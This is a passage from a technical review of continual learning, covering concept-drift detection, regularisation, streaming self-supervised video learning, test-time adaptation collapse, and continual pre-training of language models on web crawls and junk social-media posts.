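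Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, shuffled seven real datasets to remove any existing drift and then added their own. For each dataset, they tuned the detectors on the other six, whereas Iovine and colleagues used default settings. When one class suddenly took another's label, as when scooters are reclassified, SEED had an average rank of 1.1, compared with 7.1 for ADWIN and 9.9 for DDM. Most detectors were worse at catching gradual changes than abrupt ones.

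One detector in that comparison monitored only the inputs. It ranked first on every dataset when input features were suddenly swapped, but near the bottom when labels were swapped. Because such a detector ignores labels, wrong ones can't trigger it, but it also misses cases where the correct label for the same input changes.

Neither 2026 comparison varied the share of wrong labels, and Cerqueira and colleagues say that added noise was among the changes they left out. The rankings from both comparisons are therefore weak guidance for a stream whose annotators become more or less accurate over time.

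### Resets and drift-aware updates

A learner can also avoid alarms by keeping its learning rate from falling too far. *Second-Order Non-Stationary Online Learning for Regression* (Vaits, Moroshko and Crammer, 2013) studied learners that predict a number from a list of inputs, see the given answer, and update a linear formula. Standard methods keep a matrix $\Sigma$ that acts as a separate learning rate for each direction in the input space. These rates shrink as examples accumulate, which suits a fixed target but eventually stops the learner from adapting.

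They proposed two remedies. ARCOR resets $\Sigma$ when its smallest learning rate falls below a threshold, and LASER adds a small amount, $1/c$, to every rate at every step. With a single constant input of 1, LASER's update is the one for the wandering number, with $1/c$ in place of $q/r$. Setting $c=100$ gives a steady gain of 0.095. (LASER also shrinks its predictions slightly.)

Their guarantees limit *regret*, the learner's total loss minus that of a sequence of linear formulas chosen with hindsight. $V$ measures how much the formulas in that sequence change over time.

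| | ARCOR | LASER |
|---|---|---|
| $V$ adds up | The size of each change | The squared size of each change |
| Regret after $T$ examples grows at most like | $\sqrt{TV}\,\log T$ | $T^{2/3}V^{1/3}$ |

If $V$ grows slowly enough compared with $T$, the average regret shrinks towards zero. The proofs require bounded inputs and answers, and the user must know roughly how much drift to expect when choosing the threshold or $c$. Moroshko and Crammer (2013), in *A Last-Step Regression Algorithm for Non-Stationary Online Learning*, left automatic detection of the drift level to future work.

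The guarantees make no assumption about noise, but they don't ensure that the learner's answers are correct. Both the learner and the hindsight sequence are scored on the given answers, right or wrong. If the errors follow a pattern, the hindsight sequence follows it too, and a learner with low regret may have learned the annotators' mistakes.

In simulations, no method did best on every task. LASER did best when the target rotated at a constant rate, with or without noise in the answers. ARCOR beat it when the rotation slowed down and the target also jumped every 50 steps. On speech with a changing echo, ARCOR did best, and LASER did worse than every method except the one with no protection against drift. A third method, based on a filter from control engineering, beat ARCOR on the jumping target when the answers were exact, but lost its advantage when Moroshko and Crammer added noise. The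 third method's guarantee multiplies the hindsight sequence's loss by at least four, which matters little unless that loss is large.

### Step sizes that follow the noise

In *Stochastic Optimization with Non-stationary Noise*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2020) studied learning when the target is fixed but the noise changes over time. Gradient descent estimates the gradient from a sample of the data at each update, which makes the estimate noisy. Based on their theory, they recommend a step size proportional to $1/m_k$, where $m_k$ is the typical size of the gradient estimate at step $k$.

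For a convex loss (one shaped like a bowl), they bound the remaining error after $T$ steps by $2R/\sqrt T$ times a factor that depends on the noise, where $R$ is the starting distance from the solution. The factor is

$$\sqrt{\tfrac1T\sum_k m_k^2}\ \text{ for the best fixed step,}\qquad \frac{T}{\sum_k 1/m_k}\ \text{ for steps that follow } m_k .$$

The adaptive factor is never larger than the non-adaptive one. If $m_k$ is 1 for half of the run and 4 for the other half, the adaptive factor is 1.6 and the non-adaptive factor is 2.9, so adapting lowers the bound by 45%.

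This requires knowing $m_k$ in advance. Zhang and colleagues estimate it with a running average of squared gradient sizes, much as the common training algorithm RMSProp does. The estimate works if the noise changes gradually. After a single very noisy step in an otherwise low-noise run, the average stays high and the steps stay small, so the method can end up slower than using a fixed step size. One corrupted batch from the camera could have this effect.

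When the data drift, gradients grow because the model is out of date, and a running average of their size would count this growth as noise and slow the learner down. A second version of the method suggests a remedy, which is to compute two gradients from separate samples at the same parameters and measure only their difference. Random errors make the two gradients differ, but a real change shifts both in the same direction and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

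Consistent labelling errors also cancel out, so the method would treat them as real change. The theory excludes such errors by assuming that gradients are right on average. Wrong labels break that assumption, particularly when the noise is asymmetric. A smaller step reduces the random scatter in a learner's updates, but it doesn't correct an error in their average direction.

### More tasks, stronger regularisation

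Regularisation also controls the speed of adaptation, since it penalises moving away from old parameters. Karpel, Moroshko and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal L2 Regularization in High-dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, calculated how strong the penalty should be over a sequence of $T$ tasks. After each task, the learner chooses the parameters $w_t$ that minimise

$$\|X_t w-y_t\|^2+\lambda d\,\|w-w_{t-1}\|^2,$$

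where $X_t$ and $y_t$ are the task's inputs and labels, $d$ is the number of features, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. It never sees earlier data again.

Each task has its own correct linear rule, drawn independently from one distribution with mean $w^\star$, and the labels contain random errors with variance $v_z$. The theory also assumes independent input features with variance $v_x$ and a very large number of both features and examples, with a ratio $\alpha\le1$ of examples to features. For large $T$, the fixed strength that minimises the average error over all tasks is close to

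$$\lambda^\star\approx\frac{2v_x\alpha T}{\ln\!\left(\dfrac{4\alpha T v_x\|w^\star\|^2}{v_z+v_x(1+\alpha)S}\right)},$$

where $S$ measures how much the rules vary between tasks. The best strength therefore grows as $T/\ln T$.

Tracking the wandering number required a constant gain because old observations went out of date. Here the rules scatter around a fixed centre, so the first task is as informative about that centre as the last, and the learner should average more when the sequence is longer. When $\lambda$ is large, each task moves the parameters by a fraction of about $\alpha v_x/\lambda$. At the best strength, this fraction is roughly the logarithm above divided by $2T$, which is just enough to make the starting point's influence small by the end of the sequence.

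Noise also matters much less than before. With 1,000 tasks, $\alpha=0.6$ and the other quantities set to 1, quadrupling the label-noise variance raises the best strength by about 13%.

Without regularisation, more tasks don't remove the effect of noise. With 50 features and 30 examples per task, the error levels off at about 2.6 times the noise variance. With a fixed $\lambda$, the error eventually rises as tasks are added if the rules vary.

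Karpel and colleagues tested the prediction on MNIST. The model had to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 500 training images and 200 test images. Every task used the same images, but with a new set of labels flipped, averaging 20% of the total. In some runs, the underlying rule also varied between tasks. The best strength grew roughly as $T/\ln T$ for both a linear model and a two-layer network. Its exact value differed from the formula's prediction, mostly because neighbouring pixels are correlated.

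The test favors averaging because each task flips labels anew, so the learner sees every image with many independent labels. After nine tasks, a majority vote would be wrong for only about 2% of the images. A replay buffer doesn't supply new labels in this way.

In practice, they suggest tuning $\lambda$ on a short sequence and scaling it in proportion to $T$, for example multiplying it by 100 when going from 10 tasks to 1,000. Growth of $T/\ln T$ would multiply it by only 33. They prefer the simpler rule because unknown constants inside the logarithm may outweigh $T$, but the difference between 33 and 100 is large enough to justify checking a value in between.

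### What carries over to deep networks

Advice on whether to raise or lower the learning rate seems to carry over better than specific values do. In *Learning Rate Schedules in the Presence of Distribution Shift*, Fahrbach, Javanmard and colleagues (2023) found that the best learning rates typically rise when the data shift. Their experiments included neural networks. Zhang and colleagues found that gradient noise changed about tenfold during training for an image classifier and a thousandfold for a translation model, so a fixed step size is unlikely to suit a whole run. But on an older type of language model, their adaptive method only matched a carefully tuned standard one.

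Some theory covers losses that aren't convex. *Distributionally Time-Varying Online Stochastic Optimization under Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (Pun, Farokhi and Shames, 2023) bounds regret by the total change in the data distribution plus the gradient noise. The condition requires the loss to be steep wherever it is far above its minimum, so the learner can't get stuck at a poor solution. A deep network's loss may meet this condition in some regions of parameter space, but a learner can't easily check this while the data keep changing.

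Most of this theory also evaluates a learner on current data, whereas a continual learner has to keep its old skills. When hydrants first appear, a high learning rate helps the network learn them but also makes it forget trucks faster, so no single rate suits both classes. Luo and colleagues' method partly avoids this problem by giving each group of stored examples its own weight.

Unlike the one-number learner, a network with a replay buffer also stores old labels, which drift can make wrong. If the city reclassifies electric scooters as mopeds, the old label on every stored scooter becomes wrong, and replay will keep pulling the network back toward that label however fast it learns from new data. The learner would have to delete or relabel those examples as well as learn faster. If the labeling rule hadn't actually changed, it would be discarding correct labels that it may never see again.

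## Does learning without labels avoid the problem?

A learner that doesn't use labels can't pick up annotators' mistakes. In *self-supervised learning*, a network learns general visual features from unlabelled images, and labels are used only later, to train it for a particular task. In *test-time adaptation*, a trained classifier keeps updating itself on the unlabelled inputs it receives after deployment. Both methods still have to cope with near-identical frames, images seen only once and changing conditions. Test-time adaptation can also generate wrong labels itself.

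### The contrastive objective

Many self-supervised methods are *contrastive*, like the label-free training in Self-Purified Replay. The network learns to give similar features to two altered copies of a picture, which might be cropped or recoloured, and different features to the other pictures in the batch. If $z$ and $z'$ are the features of the two copies and $z_j$ those of the other pictures, a common form of the loss is

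$$\ell=-\log\frac{e^{z\cdot z'/\tau}}{e^{z\cdot z'/\tau}+\sum_j e^{z\cdot z_j/\tau}},$$

where the products measure similarity, up to a maximum of 1, and $\tau$ is a constant. To lower the loss, the network has to find whatever survives cropping and recolouring, which is often the object itself.

This works only if the other pictures show different things. Suppose $\tau=0.1$, the two copies of a truck picture have a similarity of 0.9, and the batch holds three more pictures. If those three are unrelated to the truck, with a similarity of 0.1, the loss is about 0.001. If they are the next three frames of the same truck, also with a similarity of 0.9, the loss is about 1.39. The network can then reduce the loss only by learning to tell one view of the truck from the next.

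Training on each image only once also hurts these methods, because they learn slowly. Some still improve after seeing every image 800 times. And when the subject matter drifts, nothing in the loss preserves features that aren't useful for the current images.

### One pass, near-copies and drift

In *The Challenges of Continuous Self-Supervised Learning*, Purushwalkam, Morgado and Gupta (2022) built a separate stream for each of these faults. They used SimSiam, a related method that draws the two copies together without pushing other pictures apart. To score the features, they froze the network and trained a single layer on ImageNet's labels.

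The first streams consisted of Flickr photographs. A replay buffer held the most recent images so that the network could train on each one several times before it left the buffer. The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent.

| Images in the stream | One pass, no buffer | Buffer of 16,000 | Buffer of 64,000 | Buffer of 256,000 | Many passes over all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 million | 32.3 | 41.4 | 41.8 | 41.5 | 41.9 |
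| 5 million | 14.5 | 39.9 | 41.0 | 41.5 | 41.8 |
| 1 million | 8.0 | 30.5 | 36.4 | 38.8 | 41.7 |

The learners with a buffer made as many updates as the learner with many passes. The learner without a buffer made 10 to 200 times fewer, and much of its deficit comes from this lack of training. Buffer size mattered most in the shortest stream, where the network used each image about 200 times and began to overfit the stored ones. The survey *Lifelong Representations* (2026) lists such overfitting as a general risk of replay without labels, because self-supervised learning needs more passes than supervised learning.

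Correlated frames did more damage. One kind of stream joined frames from Kinetics, a collection of short video clips. Another was KrishnaCAM, the graduate student's nine-month recording used in the *Wanderlust* benchmark. An ordinary buffer of recent images helped little on KrishnaCAM because the images in the buffer were all alike.

Purushwalkam and colleagues model this by assuming that two frames $n$ steps apart are correlated with probability $p^n$. With $p=0.99$, about half the pairs in a batch of 256 consecutive frames are correlated, compared with only 0.3% of random pairs from a 64,000-image buffer. If the scene changes a hundred times more slowly, with $p=0.9999$, about 26% of the pairs from the buffer are correlated.

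Their remedy, the *minimum-redundancy* or MinRed buffer, makes room for a new image by deleting the stored image that lies closest to its nearest neighbour:

$$i^*=\arg\min_i\,\min_{j\neq i}\,d(z_i,z_j),$$

where $d$ is the distance between two images' features. All the buffers in the next table held 64,000 images.

| Stream | No buffer | Recent images | MinRed | Frames shuffled in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
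| Kinetics, 16 frames per clip | 17.7 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 25.9 |
| Kinetics, 64 frames per clip | 7.6 | 11.7 | 31.2 | 30.7 |
| KrishnaCAM | 0.4 | 1.7 | 17.9 | 19.2 |

The drift experiment divided the full ImageNet collection of 14 million images into four groups of related classes and moved gradually from one group to the next. Every version of the learner forgot earlier groups, but the one with the MinRed buffer forgot least because its deletion rule tends to keep images unlike the current ones.

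Without labels, a buffer that favours unusual images can't fill up with mislabelled ones, but it might still collect frames of glare or of a thumb over the lens. Purushwalkam and colleagues didn't test for this, but a nine-month recording from a wearable camera presumably has plenty of such frames, and MinRed still came within 1.3 points of training on shuffled data.

### Learning from a single video

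Researchers later tested how well a system can learn without a large buffer. In *Learning from One Continuous Video Stream*, Carreira, King and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 24 hours of video in its original order, one short clip at a time. The networks learned to predict future frames or, when trained with labels, the objects and depths in those frames. Consecutive gradients pointed in much the same direction. Momentum, a standard technique that keeps a running average of past gradients, made learning worse, probably because it kept pushing the network towards the current scene.

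They scored each network both on the stream it was learning from and on separate video. If someone turns the lights off for an hour, a network can do very well on the stream by predicting black. Updating less often, for example every 2.5 seconds, improved results on the separate video but lowered them on the stream. This is the same trade-off between adapting and averaging.

With these changes and better pre-training, the sequential learner matched a standard one that received the same stream in shuffled order. The two learners had different pre-training, which had a large effect, so the result doesn't mean that order no longer mattered.

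*Learning from Streaming Video with Orthogonal Gradients* (2025) addresses the correlated gradients by training on the part of each gradient that is at right angles to earlier ones. It reports that this recovers the accuracy that three video-learning methods lose on sequential data. In *Memory Storyboard*, Yang and Ren (2025) instead group recent frames into segments in a short-term memory, then move them to a long-term memory for replay. On two collections of wearable-camera video, their features beat those of earlier continual methods that learn without labels.

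Neither remedy did well in the most recent comparison. In *I Have a Stream*, Martinović, Knobel and Asano (2026) trained a small network from scratch on a 12-hour walk through London. They then trained it further with labels on ImageNet classification and on Cityscapes, where a network must mark the objects in street scenes. In *masked reconstruction*, the network is given a quarter of an image and fills in the rest. Scores on both tasks run from 0 to 100.

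| Method | Order of frames | ImageNet | Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pre-training | – | 71.9 | 47.7 |
| Contrastive (MoCo v3) | Original | 68.7 | 52.0 |
| Memory Storyboard | Original | 71.0 | 49.2 |
| Masked reconstruction | Original | 77.1 | 61.3 |
| Masked reconstruction, orthogonal gradients | Original | 75.9 | 58.3 |
| Masked reconstruction | Shuffled | 77.0 | 63.5 |
| StreamMAE | Original | 77.5 | 63.8 |

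On ImageNet, contrastive pre-training gave worse results than no pre-training. Masked reconstruction did better because it treats each image separately, so it never pushes apart near-copies in the same batch. Its consecutive gradients were also slightly opposed rather than aligned, which may be why the orthogonal correction didn't help the small network. On a larger network, the correction raised the Cityscapes score from 58.2 to 60.6, well below the 67.8 from training on shuffled frames.

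Martinović and colleagues tested which kind of repetition does the harm by shuffling ImageNet once and feeding it through a sliding window, so that successive batches shared nearly all their images but each batch was varied. Masked reconstruction did as well as in normal training, so the harm comes mainly from near-copies within a batch. Their method, StreamMAE, varies the colours, skips three quarters of the frames in each batch and favours crops in which something has moved.

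StreamMAE has no long-term replay buffer, but its sliding window acts as a short one. The window holds 2,048 frames, about nine minutes of video, and moves forward one frame per step. Each frame is therefore available for 2,048 steps and is used in about 512 of them.

New scenes helped more than extra training. With the larger network, four passes over the London walk scored 71.7 on Cityscapes, while a single pass over 50 hours of different walks scored 73.8. Sampling the London walk four times as densely lowered the score from 69.0 to 65.2.

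Averaging the network's parameters from four points in a 95-hour run raised the Cityscapes score from 74.0 to 75.5. This hints that the final network had lost something useful during the run, though the experiment didn't measure forgetting directly.

### How a model teaches itself mistakes

Test-time adaptation starts from a classifier that has already been trained. In *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026) contrast it with ordinary continual learning. The model gets no labels, usually can't revisit its original training data, and normally makes one update per batch. It risks forgetting the ability it had when it was deployed.

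Tent, the method on which much of this work builds, minimises *entropy*, a measure of how undecided a prediction is:

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c .$$

Suppose a network gives a truck in fog a 60% probability of being a car and 40% of being a truck, which is an entropy of 0.67. An update that moves the prediction to 80% and 20% lowers the entropy to 0.50, although the network is now more wrong. The update also pushes its prediction for the next foggy truck towards "car". The loss doesn't penalize this, and a network that gives every picture a 100% probability of being a car has an entropy of zero.

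So the model trains on label noise it generates itself. These errors are consistent and concentrated in difficult images. When people made errors of this kind, they were the hardest to filter out.

Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022), in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, proposed a method called CoTTA with three safeguards:

- A "teacher", whose parameters are a slow running average of the adapting network's, supplies the training targets.
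- If the original model is unsure about an image, the teacher averages its predictions over 32 altered copies.
- After each update, 1% of the adapting network's parameters, chosen at random, return to their original values.

They tested it on CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and pixel noise, each at five strengths. In the gradual version, each corruption rises from strength 1 to 5 and falls back to 1 before the next one begins. The table gives error rates in per cent. "Recalibration" means re-estimating the average and spread of the signals inside the network from each new batch, without any learning.

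| | No adaptation | Recalibration | Tent | CoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt changes, full strength | 43.5 | 20.4 | 20.7 | 16.2 |
| Gradual changes | 24.8 | 13.7 | 30.7 | 10.4 |

Tent did worse on the gradual stream than on the abrupt one, though the images were less corrupted. A likely reason is that the gradual stream is longer, with nine stages per corruption instead of one, so mistakes have more time to build up. On CIFAR-100 with abrupt changes, Tent's error climbed from 37% on the first corruption to 90% on the fifteenth, while CoTTA's fell from 40% to 34%.

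CoTTA also remained stable on real street scenes, though the test covered only 16,000 images. Over ten rounds of fog, night, rain and snow, its score in fog went from 70.9 to 70.8, while Tent's fell from 69.0 to 61.8.

### Longer streams and a model that starts over

In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) suspected that such tests were too short. Their benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), uses 7.5 million ImageNet images in each run. Every image has two corruptions, and one gets stronger in small steps as the other fades.

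To keep changes in difficulty from blurring the comparison, they measured an ordinary network's accuracy on each combination of corruptions, using 463 million test images, and chose sequences along which that accuracy stayed roughly constant. They used three difficulty levels (easy, medium and hard), three speeds of change and three orders of corruptions, making 27 runs. A method has *collapsed* if its accuracy is below that of the same model without adaptation.

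They also proposed a deliberately simple alternative, RDumb, which adapts with ETA and resets to the original parameters every 1,000 updates. ETA is a version of entropy minimisation that skips uncertain and repetitive predictions, and EATA adds a penalty for moving away from the original parameters. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
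| Recalibration | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

On an older benchmark a tenth as long as CCC, CoTTA and ETA had both performed much better than the unadapted model. On CCC's medium and hard streams, recalibration, which learns nothing, beat every learning method except EATA and RDumb.

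Resets do little harm because ETA adapts quickly. In a separate test, ETA's accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images and then slowly declined, while RDumb resets every 64,000 images. The exact interval hardly matters, since accuracy stayed between 46.0% and 46.7% for reset intervals from 500 to 2,000 updates.

Resetting limits the damage but doesn't guarantee a gain. With a Swin transformer, a different type of network, RDumb scored 8.0% on the hard streams, below the unadapted model's 9.3%. With another transformer on the medium streams, EATA collapsed to 38.5%, below the unadapted model's 42.0%, while RDumb reached 50.2%.

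Press and colleagues also looked for a sign that would warn of a collapse in accuracy. Under entropy minimisation, the parameters kept growing in both a simplified model and a real network, but they grew sharply only after accuracy had collapsed.

### Long-run stability in 2026

CoTTA's teacher was supposed to prevent this. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, explain why it only delays it. After $n$ updates, the teacher's parameters are

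$$\theta^{\text{teacher}}_n=\beta^n\theta_0+(1-\beta)\sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta^{\,n-i}\theta^{\text{student}}_i .$$

With the usual $\beta=0.999$, the original parameters $\theta_0$ directly contribute 37% of the teacher's weighted average after 1,000 updates and under 1% after 5,000. By then the teacher is almost entirely an average of networks trained on its earlier predictions, including the wrong ones.

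Their remedy is never to update the teacher. They tried it on four methods, using both a sequence of ImageNet corruptions repeated 20 times and CCC. The unadapted model scored 18.0% on the repeated corruptions and 16.8% on CCC.

| | Repeated corruptions, averaged teacher | Repeated corruptions, frozen teacher | CCC, averaged teacher | CCC, frozen teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaContrast | 18.8 | 40.4 | 2.4 | 23.6 |
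| CoTTA | 52.8 | 35.4 | 8.3 | 26.3 |
| RoTTA | 13.2 | 32.9 | 1.1 | 21.7 |
| PETAL | 36.8 | 32.3 | 13.1 | 16.3 |

Across five benchmarks and two batch sizes, the original methods ended at least one point below the unadapted model in 21 of 40 cases. With a frozen teacher, they did so in three. But freezing the teacher slows adaptation, and CoTTA did 17 points worse with it frozen on the repeated corruptions. The original CoTTA's lead there may not last. In a run of 100 repetitions, a CoTTA teacher that updated even more slowly than usual fell well below the frozen one.

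RDumb scored 41.7% and 37.0% in the same experiments, above every frozen-teacher version. With batches of 10 images instead of 64, however, AdaContrast with a frozen teacher had a slightly higher average than RDumb over the five benchmarks.

Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, reset the model when it shows signs of collapse instead of on a fixed schedule. A collapsing model assigns nearly every input to a few classes, so they average its outputs over each batch and measure how concentrated the result is. If the concentration rises above its running average, they reset the layers nearest the output, and they reset more layers when the excess is larger. A penalty then pulls important parameters back towards values that worked earlier.

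In a rerun of the main methods on CCC, ROID was the strongest existing method on the hard streams. It continually blends the original parameters into the current ones.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| CoTTA | 17.5 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| EATA | 49.5 | 39.2 | 0.8 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| ROID, reset every 1,000 updates | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| ROID, adaptive resets | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

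EATA scored 0.8% on the hard streams in this study but 8.7% in Press and colleagues' tests, so scores from different studies are hard to compare. In this study, the adaptive resets scored highest at every difficulty. Adapting the timing and resetting only part of the network both helped. On one set of hard streams, accuracy dropped from 21.4% to 17.2% when resets followed a fixed schedule, and to 16.0% when each reset covered the whole network.

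Lim and colleagues also made the length of each stage unpredictable, which is closer to real weather. On a hard stream of this kind, plain ROID scored 16.5%, fixed resets 16.0% and adaptive resets 21.6%. When the stages were regular, fixed resets had helped by more than four points.

The method's settings were chosen on a small part of the hard CCC data, which may have inflated its results there, but it also came first on three other benchmarks. *RDumb++* (2026) tests another drift-aware variant of RDumb on streams of 1 million images, which could be too short to reveal a slow collapse.

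### What unlabelled data can't reveal

The camera cannot learn from any amount of unlabelled video that the city has reclassified electric scooters as mopeds. The survey by Maharana and colleagues and the benchmarks above cover only changes in the inputs. A deployed classifier also cannot add new classes this way. If it has never had a "hydrant" label, it can adapt to fog, but it will keep labelling hydrants as something else.

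Even collapse is hard to recognise without labels. If a model classifies 90% of a batch as trucks, it may have collapsed, or the images may come from a truck depot. Lim and colleagues accept some false alarms, and in one test a lower threshold improved accuracy despite producing more of them. A mistaken reset does less harm than a mistaken drift alarm in supervised learning, because the original model is always available to restore.

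Choosing the settings is harder, because a poor choice can destroy accuracy without being detectable from the model's own confidence. In Sójka and colleagues' tests, raising CoTTA's learning rate tenfold cut its accuracy on a long CIFAR-10 stream from 56% to 10%. Such a failure would be detectable with a small, regularly refreshed set of checked labels.

Self-supervised learning needs labels at the end to map features to classes. If the features stay frozen, wrong labels can damage only the layers on top, which take little compute to retrain. That damage can still be severe, as it was on MNIST when Self-Purified Replay ran without its label filter.

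## What has been found for language models trained on web text and user feedback?

A language model learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Nobody has to label ordinary text, because the correct answer at each position is whatever token the writer put next, even on a web page full of false claims. The text itself can still be a problem, since it may be false, shallow, out of date or written by another model. Wrong labels in the usual sense appear later, when people correct or rate the model's answers.

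### How companies update a language model

| Kind of training | What the model learns from | Common faults in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | More raw text | Low-quality, outdated or machine-written pages |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Prompts paired with example answers | Wrong or poor examples |
| Reinforcement learning | Scores for answers that the model wrote | Wrong answer keys, biased ratings |

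OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI had released five major updates in the year since launching its GPT-4o model. For each one, staff tested many small changes to the training separately and then combined them. Training started from a pre-trained base model, continued with example answers written by people or existing models, and ended with reinforcement learning. The resulting model then went through automated tests, safety checks, hands-on testing by experts and a trial with a small number of users.

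Users' ratings reach the model only at the next update in this process, unlike in online learning, where a camera system might train on every frame. The process is also less sequential than most offline continual learning. If each round of post-training starts again from a base model, mistakes learned from last month's ratings needn't remain in the parameters. In a research setting, *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) also starts every new model from an identical base, though its training set grows at every step.

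### Eleven years of web crawls

Restarting takes much more computation in pre-training, where the data run to trillions of tokens. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could instead keep training as new web pages arrive. Its benchmark uses 114 web snapshots that the non-profit archive Common Crawl collected from May 2013 to July 2024. A model with 3 billion parameters trained on 110 billion tokens from the first snapshot, then on a much smaller, fixed number for each later snapshot (about 2.9 billion in the longer runs).

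They compared these models with one trained on all the snapshots together. The next table shows each model's excess loss, which is the difference in average loss per token, for runs totalling 440 billion tokens; lower is better. An excess of 0.08 means that the model's perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between, is about 8% higher.

| Method | Earlier snapshots | Current snapshot | Future snapshots |
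|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| New data only, with falling learning rates | 0.058 | −0.002 | 0.148 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 0.055 | 0.011 | 0.152 |
| Equal replay of every snapshot | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.164 |
| Half new data, half replay | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.151 |
| Half and half, with falling learning rates | −0.002 | 0.016 | 0.154 |
| Retraining from scratch about every two years | −0.003 | 0.037 | 0.163 |

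Without replay, the model performed best on current web text but forgot older text. Replaying all snapshots equally fixed the forgetting but left too little new text in the mix, only 1% of the training data by the hundredth snapshot. Making the new snapshot half of each round's training data worked better overall. Combined with falling learning rates, this nearly matched or beat periodic retraining on all three measures while using 2.6 times less compute.

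The negative scores should be read with caution because the reference model had trained on only 220 billion tokens, half as many as these runs. When the continual model also had 220 billion, the half-and-half mix had an excess of 0.024 on earlier snapshots, so seeing the data in order still hurts performance somewhat.

As with the one-number learner, lower learning rates protected old knowledge but slowed the learning of new text. The best peak rate for the later snapshots was one-thirtieth of the rate used for the first, and higher rates made every measure worse.

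The effect of replay also depended on the subject. On questions about mathematics, equal replay lowered the excess loss for earlier periods from 0.048 to −0.025. On documentation for PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016 that changes quickly, it raised the excess loss from −0.020 to 0.106. Li and colleagues attribute this to replay giving too much weight to pages from before PyTorch existed. Replay also hurt on Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions, but helped on NumPy, a much older library. The reclassified scooters posed the same problem, but here one replay setting has to serve thousands of subjects that change at different speeds. Li and colleagues suggest adapting the replay ratio or adding dates to documents, but tested neither.

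Two features of the experiment make it easier than continual learning from raw data. The learner could replay anything from any earlier snapshot, so it never had to choose what to keep in a small buffer. The pages had also been filtered, and near-duplicates within each snapshot had been removed. Li and colleagues left out a final quality filter because it had been trained on pages from every period, so using it would have leaked information from the future. They didn't vary the quality of the text, so the benchmark measures the effects of time but not the effects of worsening text.

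### Training on junk posts

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, varied quality directly. They continued the pre-training of four small models on posts from Twitter, now X, and used two definitions of junk:

- By *engagement*, junk posts were under 30 tokens long and had more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. Control posts were over 100 tokens long and had none.
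- By *content*, a language model sorted posts into junk, such as clickbait and conspiracy theories, and better-quality posts. It agreed with three graduate students 76% of the time.

Under the engagement definition, each set held about 1.2 million tokens, compared with the trillions used in ordinary pre-training. Every model then went through the same short instruction fine-tuning. The table shows results for Meta's Llama 3 8B as the share of junk increased. "Reasoning" is accuracy on school science questions that the model answers step by step, "long text" covers tasks that involve finding information in long passages, and "risk" measures how readily the model follows harmful instructions, so lower is better.

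| Share of junk | Engagement: reasoning | Engagement: long text | Engagement: risk | Content: reasoning | Content: long text | Content: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Twitter training | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
| 0% (control posts only) | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 | 76.6 | 93.8 | 83.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 68.6 | 77.6 | 93.4 | 85.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 89.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 | 89.6 |
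| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 90.6 | 77.6 | 92.9 | 89.8 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 | 67.7 | 86.2 | 84.4 |

Training only on junk clearly damaged the models. Smaller proportions of junk did much less damage, and when junk was defined by content, replacing a fifth of it with better posts fully restored reasoning. A web crawl with 20% junk may therefore be fairly safe for reasoning, at least if the rest of the data is sound.

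Training only on the control set of long, unpopular posts lowered the reasoning score by 5 points, a quarter of the drop from junk posts. Under the content definition, the control model scored 83.8 for safety risk and the junk model 84.4, so nearly all of the rise in risk came from training on Twitter posts of any kind. Earlier research had found that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, and that probably happened here too. No run mixed in ordinary web text, the kind of replay that prevented forgetting in the web-crawl experiment.

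Popular posts also tend to differ from unpopular ones in length, so Xing and colleagues tested the two features separately. Selecting by popularity alone produced a 16.6-point gap in reasoning between junk and control, compared with 10.0 for length alone. Length had a larger effect than popularity on tasks with long passages, and a much larger effect on safety. It is unclear why popularity matters. The most common fault by far in the failed answers was skipping the reasoning and going straight to a conclusion, which looks like imitation of short, punchy posts, but popular posts must differ from ignored ones in many other ways.

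Training on clean data only partly repaired the model, which suggests that it had picked up more than a habit of brevity. Xing and colleagues tried up to 50,000 instruction examples, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, and separately up to 2.4 million tokens of ordinary web text. The instruction examples helped more. The best repaired models were still 17.3 points behind the original in reasoning, 9 on long text and 17.4 on safety, compared with the gaps of 20, 23 and 27 points in the table before the repairs. Long-text ability recovered the most, while reasoning barely improved.

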